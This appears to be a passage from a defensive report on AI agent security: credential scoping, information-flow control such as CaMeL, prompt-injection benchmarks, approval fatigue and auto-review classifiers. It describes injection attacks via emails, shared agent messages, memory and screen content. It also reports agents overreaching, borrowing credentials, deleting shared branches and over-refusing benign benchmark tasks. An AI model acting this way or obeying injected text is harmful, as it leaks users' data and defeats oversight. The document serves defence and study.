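Limiting an agent's permissions starts with giving it an identity. OpenAI advises building this identity from facts including the agent's software, the running instance, its task and its session. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) would also record the operator, the person who authorised the work, the available tools and an expiry time. They warn of "shadow agents" that nobody has registered. A request from one may reach a server with only a generic key, which doesn't identify who is responsible. They also want a new approval whenever an agent gains a tool, because an agent approved to read a calendar may later be able to send email without any change to its code.

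The company keeps the agent's credentials outside the sandbox. Anthropic recommends that the agent send its requests without credentials to a proxy, which checks the destination, adds the credential and forwards the request. An attacker who takes over the agent then has no credential to copy. If the traffic is encrypted, the proxy has to decrypt it to add the credential. The alternative is to give the agent a custom tool, such as a program outside the sandbox that receives the agent's version-control commands and logs in to the code host on its behalf.

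Secrets can still reach the agent through project files. Anthropic advises leaving files such as local settings, cloud credentials, package registry tokens and private keys out of any folder the agent can see, even a read-only one. The proxy also doesn't limit what its credential allows. If the key opens every repository, the agent can use it on any of them through the proxy without ever seeing the key.

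An agent's credentials should be narrow and short-lived. In OpenAI's scheme, the user's request creates a task token that is tied to the user and the running agent and can record the permitted purpose and scope. The harness exchanges this token for a short-lived credential that covers one resource and one kind of action. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026), GitHub can already issue tokens that last one hour and work only for named repositories and permissions. An hour is still long enough for about 160 actions at 2.7 actions a minute, the average rate in the attack on Hugging Face.

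An agent has to prove what it is before it receives its first credential. Surapani and colleagues suggest that this proof should identify the running program but grant no access. A separate service would grant authority to act only after checking the user, the policy and the proposed action.

Finally, the affected system checks each action when the request arrives. CoSAI says this check should cover who is acting, what the action is, which resource it touches and under what conditions. In the gym example, the server would look up who owned the reservation and refuse to cancel it if it belonged to someone else. OpenAI similarly advises placing a control as close as possible to the effect it limits. For example, a payment service would enforce the payment threshold.

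Only the gym could have added that check to its server. Andrew could have set up a partial substitute, such as a tool that could cancel only his own reservations, but few home users would think to.

### What the coding agent may actually do

A simple rule combines the limits from these steps:

effective permission = user's rights ∩ agent's grant ∩ task's scope

The symbol ∩ means that an action has to appear in all three sets. The table applies the rule to the agent fixing the parser bug. The permissions are invented but typical. Here the parser feeds the company's payroll system, and the agent serves many developers.

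| Action | Developer's rights | Agent's grant | Task's scope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the parser's code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Write to a new branch of the parser repository | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Open a draft pull request there | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Change the company website's code | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Merge the fix into the main code | Yes | No | No | Refused |
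| Read the payroll code that uses the parser | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |

The last row is the easiest for companies to get wrong. Reading the payroll code might help the agent fix the bug, and the agent reads that code for other developers. If the system checked only the agent's grant and the task, this developer could use the agent to read code that the company doesn't let them see.

Real tokens are often far wider than this. In an example from Parkinson and colleagues, a developer connects a coding assistant to GitHub with an older kind of access token. The assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the developer can reach. If there are 50 repositories, then

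40 tools × 50 repositories = 2,000 combinations

The figure is rough, since some tools may not act on a single repository. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools there, which count as two combinations. A token limited to reading that repository would be safer, but the developer may next ask the assistant to fix a failing build, which requires write access that summarising doesn't need.

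Some agents also hand part of their work to sub-agents, and the rule for them is

sub-agent's authority ⊆ parent's authority

A sub-agent may do only what its parent may do, and it should usually have far fewer permissions. If the coding agent asks a sub-agent to find every place that uses the parser, the sub-agent needs read access to one repository for a few minutes, not permission to open pull requests.

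Surapani and colleagues describe a token suited to delegation, called a macaroon. Its holder can add restrictions, such as a time limit or a single permitted destination, before passing it on. The server that receives the macaroon must be able to interpret these restrictions. If it can't, CoSAI says the delegation should fail rather than proceed with wider authority.

Even a valid, correctly narrowed token may reach the server with no indication of the user or the task, because the main agent gives the sub-agent only a summary of the request. Parkinson and colleagues add that if a system gives each agent an allowance, sub-agents should share their parent's. Otherwise an agent could increase its allowance by creating more agents.

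The subset rule also fails if agents can borrow one another's credentials, as OpenAI's agents did through their message board in July. Surapani and colleagues describe proof-of-possession tokens, which work only for a program that also controls a matching cryptographic key, so an agent that copied just the token could not use it. But these tokens verify only who is calling, so a legitimate holder can still use one for the wrong purpose.

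### Least privilege at five levels

Companies were giving software too much access long before they had agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis in which accounts across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows that found 99.8% over-privileged. For an agent, a company can narrow access at several levels:

- **Tool:** the coding agent has tools for reading files, running approved tests and proposing changes, but none for deploying code.
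- **Call:** the agent may open one draft pull request for this task, and each call needs its own authorisation.
- **Argument:** the pull-request tool accepts only the parser repository as its target.
- **Returned data:** test logs reach the agent without any customer records or keys they contain.
- **Delegation:** a sub-agent that searches the code receives read access only.

Limits on tools are the easiest to set. When Goel removed a command tool that his test agent didn't need, the agent no longer went beyond its task in any of ten runs. It completed its task in six of those runs, compared with seven of ten when it had the tool. Tool limits need maintenance, though. OpenAI warns that an update can add a write function to a read-only connector, and recommends blocking new functions until their owner has reviewed them.

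A list of allowed tools would not have helped much in the gym case if the agent legitimately needed to cancel Andrew's own bookings. The right and wrong calls would have used the same function with different reservation numbers, so the limit had to apply to the argument. Limits on returned data also matter, because once a secret is in the agent's context, the agent can repeat it in any message it is allowed to send.

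Models do not reliably restrict themselves. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 models in 544 scenarios where a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six of the models chose the more powerful tool in over 30% of cases. *FORTIS* (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on choosing tools and skills (packaged instructions for a kind of task) from ordinary documentation, without labels showing each one's privileges. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) summarises the result as substantial over-privilege. It also reports that models can be trained to choose powerful tools less often without becoming worse at using tools in general. This training works at the model layer, so the agent still has more authority than it needs.

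### Working out what a task needs

No company can set the scope of every task by hand. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested an automatic method on a fictional company with six departments and 15 permissions. A fixed list defines which permissions each department may hold. A small language model reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task requires, and the agent receives only those that are also on the department's list.

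Noyan weighted the permissions by risk. Four counted three points each, eight counted two and three counted one, so an agent with all of them scored

4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31 points

On 100 test tasks, the combined method removed an average of 26.15 points, or 84.4%. The department ceilings alone removed 27.9%. These results are good evidence that a role is too broad a basis for an agent's permissions, but the 84.4% figure overstates how well the method works, since a system that refused everything would score 100%. In 23 of the tasks, the agent lost at least one permission it needed.

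Before the test, Noyan decided that a configuration would be fit for real use only if it withheld a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and its precision, the share of granted permissions that were needed, averaged at least 0.90. No configuration met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model, withheld a needed permission in 11% of tasks, compared with 21% for the small model at the same setting. But it granted an unnecessary permission in 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the small model.

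Noyan blames the permissions more than the models. A single permission covered reading every database, harmless or confidential, and accounted for 34% of the remaining weighted excess. Splitting it up would probably reduce the excess, but it is less clear that this would reduce the false refusals, which were spread almost evenly over twelve permissions.

Fixed rules also caused false refusals. One rule in Noyan's design removed web access from any agent that could also read uploaded files. When he applied it to the department ceilings without the classifier, it blocked 28 of the data department's 90 legitimate tasks. None of the 28 involved an uploaded file, but the rule still applied because every department had permission to read uploaded files.

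Some requests are too vague for any method to work out which permissions the agent needs. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to triage some tickets, which could mean labelling, reassigning or closing them. Guessing too narrowly stops the agent halfway, and guessing too broadly gives it permissions it doesn't need. Noyan's classifier runs before the agent starts, so text the agent reads later cannot change the result, but an attacker who can alter the task description can still obtain extra permissions.

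*SkillScope* (2026) deals with skills in which the same action can be necessary for one task and excessive for another. It modifies the skill so that a risky action runs only when the user's current task calls for it. A language model helps judge whether an action matches the task, so its mistakes can make the restriction wrong.

Parkinson and colleagues propose starting with very little access and letting the agent acquire more as it works. Each extra permission is a lease that expires, and it draws on a budget for as long as the agent holds it. Writing costs more than reading, and repeated requests raise the price. The model sees the prices and can return a permission early. In their illustration, an agent fixing a failing build reads the code for six minutes at 1.5 units a minute, then holds read and write access for six minutes at 14:

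6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units

Taking both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would use 20 × 12 = 240 units of the budget. The authors chose these numbers as an illustration, and it is not yet known whether models would respond to the prices. Because the budget is enforced outside the model, it would limit even an agent that ignored them. But it limits only how long an agent holds access, and copying a private file takes seconds. The authors therefore want a permission to be forbidden outright, or to need approval for each use, if its misuse can't be undone.

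Many older services cannot grant narrow permissions, even when a company knows exactly which one it wants to give an agent. Many online services use OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise one program to use their account on another. A typical OAuth permission lets a program send email without limiting the recipients, subject or task. A newer extension can specify these limits, but only if the service supports it.

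If a company follows CoSAI's advice to refuse access whenever a service's permissions can't express the limit, its agents will be unable to use many existing systems. The company can instead put a gateway in front of the service. The gateway holds the broad credential, accepts only narrow requests and performs them itself. This works as long as the agent has no other route to the service, but the gateway then becomes the kind of deputy Hardy described and must check whose authority it is using.

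### Should an agent have its own identity?

When the coding agent opens a pull request, the code host could record it under the developer's name or the agent's. Security specialists disagree about which identity should determine what the agent may do.

If an agent has a separate identity from the developer, as OpenAI recommends, the company can tell from the logs which actions came from software. It can also suspend the agent without locking the developer out, and give the agent fewer rights than the developer has. Parkinson and colleagues note that industry guidance gives the same advice, but they doubt it is easy to follow, because no fixed set of permissions suits a general-purpose agent's varied work.

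The main argument for inheriting the user's identity is that an agent with its own account tends to collect the rights needed by everyone it serves. That is how Goel's enterprise agent came to fetch code for people who couldn't open it themselves. He recommends tokens that carry the user's authority and cannot exceed it, though he says they need extra infrastructure, can complicate workflows and make the agent less autonomous. The tokens also have to be narrower than the user's own access. Handing over a personal token is the most dangerous way to let an agent inherit a developer's identity, because the agent gets all of the developer's access, including all 2,000 combinations.

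Relying on only the agent's identity or only the user's has weaknesses, so the best approach is to use both. Surapani and colleagues recommend combining a credential that identifies the running program with one that shows whose authority it is using. The server can then apply both the user's limits and the agent's.

However, many services accept only one identity, so companies still have to choose between the user's and the agent's. For an assistant that works for one person, a narrowed version of that person's rights is usually safer, because the agent can never do more than its user. An agent that runs overnight for a whole team has no single user whose rights it can inherit, so it is better to give it its own account with few permissions and a gateway that checks what each requester is entitled to.

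Neither arrangement yet works well between organisations. A gym that receives a request from an unfamiliar assistant would need to know who vouches for the assistant, whether that approval is still valid and which member it represents. Surapani and colleagues list these as open problems, along with how much of the chain of delegation to reveal to the service and who is liable when an agent causes harm.

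An agent's technical identity does not determine who is liable for its actions. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer quoted by The Next Web, points out that software cannot be liable because it is not a legal person. In the gym case, liability could fall on Andrew, the developers of OpenClaw, Anthropic or the gym, and there is little settled law for deciding among them.

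## How can an agent read untrusted content without leaking private data?

An email assistant can leak its user's mail even if it holds only the credentials it needs, because it has to read private messages, send replies, and read messages from strangers. If a stranger's message gets it to forward private mail to an attacker, the mail server handles the forwarded message as an ordinary email from a valid user. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits outgoing email, injected text can still get sensitive data out in a plausible message. Preventing such leaks requires controlling where data can go after the agent has read it.

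### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities that allow an attacker to steal data when one agent has them all:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

In Willison's example, a stranger emails his assistant, claiming that Willison wants his password reset emails forwarded to a certain address and then deleted. The inbox contains both private data and untrusted content, and the assistant can send data out by email. The model may ignore the message, but it can't reliably tell that the instruction didn't come from Willison. Removing the assistant's access to private data, its exposure to untrusted content, or its ability to send mail would block the leak.

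| Capability removed | How the assistant changes | Why the reset emails stay private | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | It handles a separate mailbox for public enquiries | There are no reset emails in that mailbox | Help with personal mail |
| Untrusted content | It reads only text the user wrote | The stranger's message never reaches the model | Help with incoming mail |
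| External communication | It shows summaries on screen and can't send mail, load images or open links | The model may obey, but it can't deliver the emails | Automatic replies |

Willison generally recommends removing external communication, because an agent stays useful without it. His collection *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which limits outbound network requests. OpenAI began offering it widely in June 2026. Injected text can still distort ChatGPT's answers in this mode. The trifecta describes only leaks, and an assistant that can't send anything could still obey an injected instruction to delete mail.

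Developers often overlook one of the ways data can leave an agent's system. Microsoft let its Copilot Cowork agent email the user's own inbox without approval, but opening such an email could load images from an outside server, and the image requests could carry data. Claude's web-fetching tool could visit only addresses the user had typed, addresses a search had returned, and links on pages it had already fetched. In July 2026, Willison reported that Ayush Paul had used links on fetched pages to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic removed the tool's permission to follow such links.

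Users who combine tools from different suppliers have the least protection, because each supplier can fix the vulnerabilities in its own product but none controls the combination.

### Labels that limit where data can go

Removing a capability also blocks harmless messages. For example, an assistant that has read a stranger's email could still safely send a colleague a meeting agenda. Information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s, instead decides whether to allow each message individually. The system labels every piece of data, and anything derived from several pieces inherits the strictest of their labels. Data can be sent only to destinations cleared for its label.

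*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the two usual kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted. A confidentiality label marks it as public or secret, or lists the people who may read it. With lists of readers, the rules for combining two sources are

readers(result) = readers(source 1) ∩ readers(source 2)

trusted(result) = trusted(source 1) and trusted(source 2)

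Suppose Dana asks her assistant to send Bob a summary of a project plan and some meeting notes. Dana, Bob and Priya may read the plan, and Dana and Bob may read the notes:

{Dana, Bob, Priya} ∩ {Dana, Bob} = {Dana, Bob}

Bob is on the resulting list, and his address comes from Dana's own contacts, which the system trusts. The message goes out.

Now suppose a stranger's email persuades the model to add figures from the salary file, which only Dana and Priya may read, and to send the result to an outside address:

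{Dana, Bob} ∩ {Dana, Priya} = {Dana}

The system refuses because the outsider isn't on the list and the address came from untrusted text. A more persuasive email from the stranger wouldn't change this, since the check doesn't depend on the model's judgment of the email.

The rules are harder to apply inside an ordinary agent. Everything the model has read sits in one context, so a cautious system must assume that each output derives from all of it. After Dana's assistant opens one email from a stranger, every later action counts as untrusted. *Sightline* (2026) uses "label creep" to mean data picking up labels from inputs that did not affect it. One way to avoid this is to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

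### From two models to CaMeL

In 2023 Willison proposed dividing the work between a privileged model, which plans and calls tools but never sees untrusted content, and a quarantined model, which reads that content but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's output by name without reading it. For example, it can ask the harness to display "email summary 1". Instructions hidden in a stranger's email can therefore corrupt the summary but can't add a step to the plan.

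*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) discusses a flaw in this design. If a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in meeting notes, the quarantined model has to extract the address. Text hidden in the notes could make it return an attacker's address instead. The plan would still run exactly as written, but the document would go to the wrong person.

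Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind identified this flaw in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and built CaMeL to fix it. CaMeL combines the two models with information-flow control. If a user asks it to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting, it works as follows:

1. The privileged model sees the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program gets the last email, extracts an address and sends the reminder.
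2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program line by line, fetches the email. It tags the email with its source and with who may read it.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns something in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter stores the address and records that it came from the email, so the address counts as untrusted too.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks a policy for the email tool. If the address is one the user already trusts, the reminder goes out. If not, the system can ask the user.

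*CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that injected text reaching the quarantined model can therefore only alter a stored value. The policy check is meant to catch a bad value before it does harm. But somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and users tend to stop reading approval requests when they receive many of them. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that prompt injection isn't fully solved.

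### How many tasks CaMeL can still do

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a bank, the messaging service Slack and a travel service. The benchmark combines 97 ordinary tasks with 35 attack goals to make 949 test cases. In each case, the testers plant the attacker's instructions in data that the agent's tools return, then record whether the agent completes the user's task and whether it carries out the attack.

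*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises the result by saying that nearly all attacks were eliminated and task performance was comparable. Later measurements support the claim about attacks better than the claim about performance. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks with its policies on and off, using GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5. They also tested their own agent, Randori.

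| System | Tasks completed without attacks (GPT-5.2, MiMo-v2.5) | Successful attacks, both models |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 66.7%, 70.8% | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5%, 37.5% | 0 of 588 |
| Randori | 75%, 64.6% | 2 of 864 |

With only 16 tasks, the completion rates are uncertain by roughly 20 percentage points or more in either direction. Even so, the policies reduced the number of tasks CaMeL completed by almost half. They stopped very few attacks because most attacks failed without them. In 97 of the 144 banking combinations, the attack needs a tool or file that the user's task would never call for, so the plan doesn't include that tool or file. These results probably understate how useful the policies are, since an attacker who knew about CaMeL would concentrate on altering values.

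Planning without seeing the data also makes agents complete fewer tasks, even with no policies. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL without policies on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks that several agents complete together. The completion rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points, so better planners seem to cope better with the restriction.

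The AgentDojo benchmark has weaknesses. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found a task that no agent could complete because the planted text replaces the bill the user wants paid. In a multi-agent version of the benchmark, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks even without an attack, perhaps because it associated the test environment with attacks. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in that version without CaMeL, so the benchmark can no longer be used to measure how much CaMeL would help such a model against better attacks.

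### Repairing the tracking, and getting tasks back

Garby and colleagues also found two gaps in CaMeL's tracking. The first is that CaMeL updates a value's label only when the program changes the value, but a program can also reveal a secret by leaving a value unchanged. The second is that CaMeL retries failed programs in a loop that its tracking doesn't cover. Each attempt can reveal one bit of a secret by whether the policy blocks it, so repeated attempts could leak the whole secret.

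The agent Randori runs entirely inside a small programming language that tracks every value. A computer-checked proof shows that the language has a property called noninterference. Roughly, this means that secret data can't change the probability of anything an outsider sees, apart from whether the program finishes. Randori tests its program on made-up data before touching real accounts, so its retries reveal nothing.

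Randori recovers many of the lost tasks through endorsement, an explicit statement in the program that a particular piece of untrusted data is acceptable. The planner must write the endorsement before it sees any outside data. Both successful attacks exploited endorsement. The user had told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. One of the two attacks that succeeded against CaMeL in its original evaluation involved the same task. Flow control can't prevent this kind of attack, because the user has asked the agent to follow the instructions in an untrusted document. The system can only refuse the task or have someone check the payment.

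Other designs try to lose fewer tasks in other ways:

- FIDES, from Microsoft, lets the planner work one step at a time and hides untrusted results from it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) reports a modest loss of completed tasks. Garby and colleagues note that FIDES deliberately ignores secrets that leak through a program's choice of steps.
- *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets a model that has read untrusted data keep using tools, within limits set by the labels. It reports about twice as many completed Slack tasks as CaMeL with policies on. The comparison that Garby and colleagues quote from the same project is much closer, at 8 of 21 tasks against 7, so the advantage may depend on the model or version.
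- *Sightline* estimates which inputs actually influenced a tool call and drops the labels of the rest. No attack got through in its AgentDojo test, but it kept the right labels in almost all attack cases rather than all of them, so its protection is partly statistical.

### When untrusted text becomes trusted

Labels protect data only while they stay attached, and agents often pass text to each other without them. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and an orchestrator instructed the other two. The orchestrator correctly treated the applicant data as untrusted, but included a summary of it in its instructions to the messaging agent, which treated all of the instructions as its user's request. Text planted in the database could therefore add a step to the messaging agent's plan, and the agent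 emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

The proposed remedy gives each agent one channel for instructions and another for data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Averaged over five models, attacks on the multi-agent version of AgentDojo succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with the two channels. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 36.1%, 0.5% and 0%. Adding the second channel lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 percentage points.

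Anthropic warns of the same mistake in less formal systems. A sub-agent can protect the main agent by reading a web page and returning only structured facts. But if the main agent trusts those facts more than the page because they came from a sub-agent, an attacker can gain that extra trust by going through the sub-agent.

Memory can remove labels in a similar way. Many agents save notes, project instructions and state between sessions and reload them at every start. If injected text gets into those files, the agent reloads it each time, long after the user has closed the page it came from. Christodorescu and colleagues include an attack on ChatGPT's long-term memory among their 11 real cases. Chu cites a study in which attackers planted false memories through ordinary queries alone, and 98.2% of the injections succeeded. That figure measures how often the text got into memory, and the agent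 would still have to act on it to do harm.

A company could store each note with the label of its source, but an agent that reads many web pages would soon have a mostly untrusted memory. Anthropic expects to need classifiers that inspect saved material when a session starts. Chu found no benchmark that measures attacks across sessions, so it is hard to tell how well either approach works.

### Why browsers and desktops are harder

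CaMeL's policies depend on tools whose purpose is clear, such as one for sending email, so they don't suit an agent that mostly clicks and types. Such an agent also normally looks at the screen before every action, which CaMeL forbids its planner to do.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes out in advance what to do in each situation that might arise. A separate model answers questions about the screen, such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and the interpreter follows the matching branch. These plans are far longer, averaging about 40 branches compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo tasks.

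The system kept up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 of the benchmark's automatically scored tasks without the restriction. With the restriction, the system solved 62 of those 109 within five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on the first. The 57% figure overstates practical performance, because a user would need some way to recognise the successful attempt, and some failed attempts would already have changed files.

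Attackers can't add actions to these plans, but they can influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one test, an advertisement disguised as a cookie banner led the agent to click through to the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm each answer, but attacks got past both checks. Rules on web traffic can add some protection for browser agents, but desktop programs often have no equivalent place to apply them.

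### What training and classifiers achieve

Where flow control would limit an agent too much, developers rely more on training and classifiers. These defences let the agent take on any task, and they have improved quickly. The table shows published results for Claude models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* is the source for Opus 4.5, VentureBeat for Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's May 2026 article for Opus 4.7. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* is the source for the Opus 4.8 browser result, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is the source for the remaining results.

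| Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 4.7% on one attempt, 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, safeguards on | 57.1% after 200 attempts |
| Opus 4.7 | Gray Swan, agent red teaming | About 0.1% on one attempt, 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser agent, safeguards on | 0.5% per attempt |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general test | 5.5% after 15 attempts |
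| Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan, general test | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |

The 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 5–6% for Opus 4.7 come from different tests, so they can't be compared. The two results on the general Gray Swan test are comparable, and they show attack success falling by more than half from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Attack success also depends heavily on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment but often failed in a graphical interface. In browsers, safeguards outside the model cut the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%.

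Repeated attempts help an attacker less than simple arithmetic suggests. If every attempt against Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance, then

probability of at least one success in 100 attempts = 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

The measured figure was 63%, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. An average therefore hides a few where the agent is quite easy to hijack, and a company can't assume that its own agent will be used in one of the harder scenarios.

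Results also depend on the attacker. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that two earlier methods for training a model to write attacks found none that worked against frontier models. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker from OpenAI that did substantially better than human attackers on scenarios from a 2025 competition. An attack success rate of zero may therefore not hold against a better attacker.

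In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether to approve the agent's actions. Anthropic commissioned the test. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate would be below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But the attempts covered only 72 scenarios, so the uncertainty is larger.

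Willison wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any classifier could catch a malicious software package whose documentation includes an instruction to run an ordinary-looking command before the tests, because developers run such commands all the time. The coding agent fixing the parser bug could easily come across a package like that. If its sandbox contains no secrets and can't send the source code anywhere, the command can run without leaking anything.

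## How are harmful actions noticed and stopped in time?

Even good limits leave room for harm, because an agent that can do useful work can also do it wrongly. If the coding agent fixing the parser bug has a credential that can delete branches (separate lines of work on the code), it can delete a colleague's branch. A company also needs to check risky actions before they run, notice harmful ones that get through, and stop the agent before it does more harm.

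### How much people catch when they approve each action

When Claude Code launched, it could read files freely but needed the user's approval to change a file, run a command or use the network. Within weeks, Anthropic saw approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they get more of them. Users approved about 93% of prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

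An experiment in the same article is better evidence of carelessness than a high approval rate, since most of the commands were probably harmless. A research company had 1,053 paid professional testers work with a coding agent and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Developers may do better in real work, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little at stake. But fatigue, not low stakes, explains the decline during a session.

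Tired users also turn off permission prompts. In June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered a whole programming language such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks disabled.

The sandbox cut prompts by 84%, so a developer who would have answered 100 in a day answers 16. The figure doesn't show whether people read those 16 more carefully.

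Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Supervising this way saves effort, but the user has to be technical and attentive enough to notice when the agent starts doing the wrong thing. It is unlikely to work for someone running several agents at once.

### Decisions that merit a person

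Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Many of those rejections probably reflect taste more than concern about safety. They still suggest that people think about a question when it comes up rarely and concerns the outcome of the work.

OpenAI advises companies to set an explicit limit, an approval rule and a recovery plan for production changes, movements of sensitive data, and significant financial or external actions. Approval is most valuable for actions that nobody can reverse, such as deleting the only copy of a database, and for those that create a new commitment, such as the invoice agent's subscription renewal. Overwriting a scratch file has neither property, so asking for approval wastes the reviewer's attention.

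OpenAI recommends that approval prompts show the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, because a reviewer learns little from the name of a familiar service. A manager is more likely to stop a request to "send the payroll file to an outside address" than one to "use the email tool". Approval should grant permission for a limited time, so that the agent's authority doesn't grow with every exception.

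The reviewer should usually be someone other than the person who gave the agent its instructions. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the employee who pasted in the malicious prompt believed it was routine work and might well have approved the resulting command.

### Automated review in Claude Code

Companies increasingly use a second model to review actions that don't merit a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced such a reviewer in March. It became the default on most individual and team plans in August. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains what happens to each action:

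1. Actions that can't change anything, such as searching text, run immediately. So do edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them later through version control.
2. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, which makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking.
3. If the quick check flags an action, the same model examines it again with step-by-step reasoning and makes the final decision.
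4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and turns to the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. The agent therefore can't argue for its own action, and text planted on a web page can't reach the classifier directly. But the classifier sometimes lacks a fact it needs, such as whether the job an agent is about to cancel belongs to the user. A separate check scans tool results and warns the agent about likely prompt injections.

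Auto mode mainly targets overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes further than the user authorised. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, and the deletion was irreversible. Auto mode is meant to block such a command.

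In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and caught about 83% of 52 real overeager actions. Because the second sample was so small, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 91%. The quick check alone caught 93% but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to.

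### What the rates mean for 10,000 actions

The effect of these rates depends on how many actions are harmful, which nobody knows precisely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives a rough guide from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose reviewer checks only actions that would leave the sandbox. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. Some denials may have been mistakes, and the reviewer may have missed other harmful actions, but seven denials in 10,000 actions suggest that the harmful share is small.

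Suppose that 0.1% of an agent's actions are harmful. At Anthropic's rates, a run of 10,000 actions would give

harmful actions = 10,000 × 0.001 = 10

caught = 10 × 0.83 = 8.3

missed = 10 − 8.3 = 1.7

harmless actions blocked = 9,990 × 0.004 ≈ 40

The table repeats the calculation for a lower and a higher share.

| Assumed harmful share | Harmful actions | Caught | Missed | Harmless actions blocked | Blocks that are correct |
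|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 40 | 2% |
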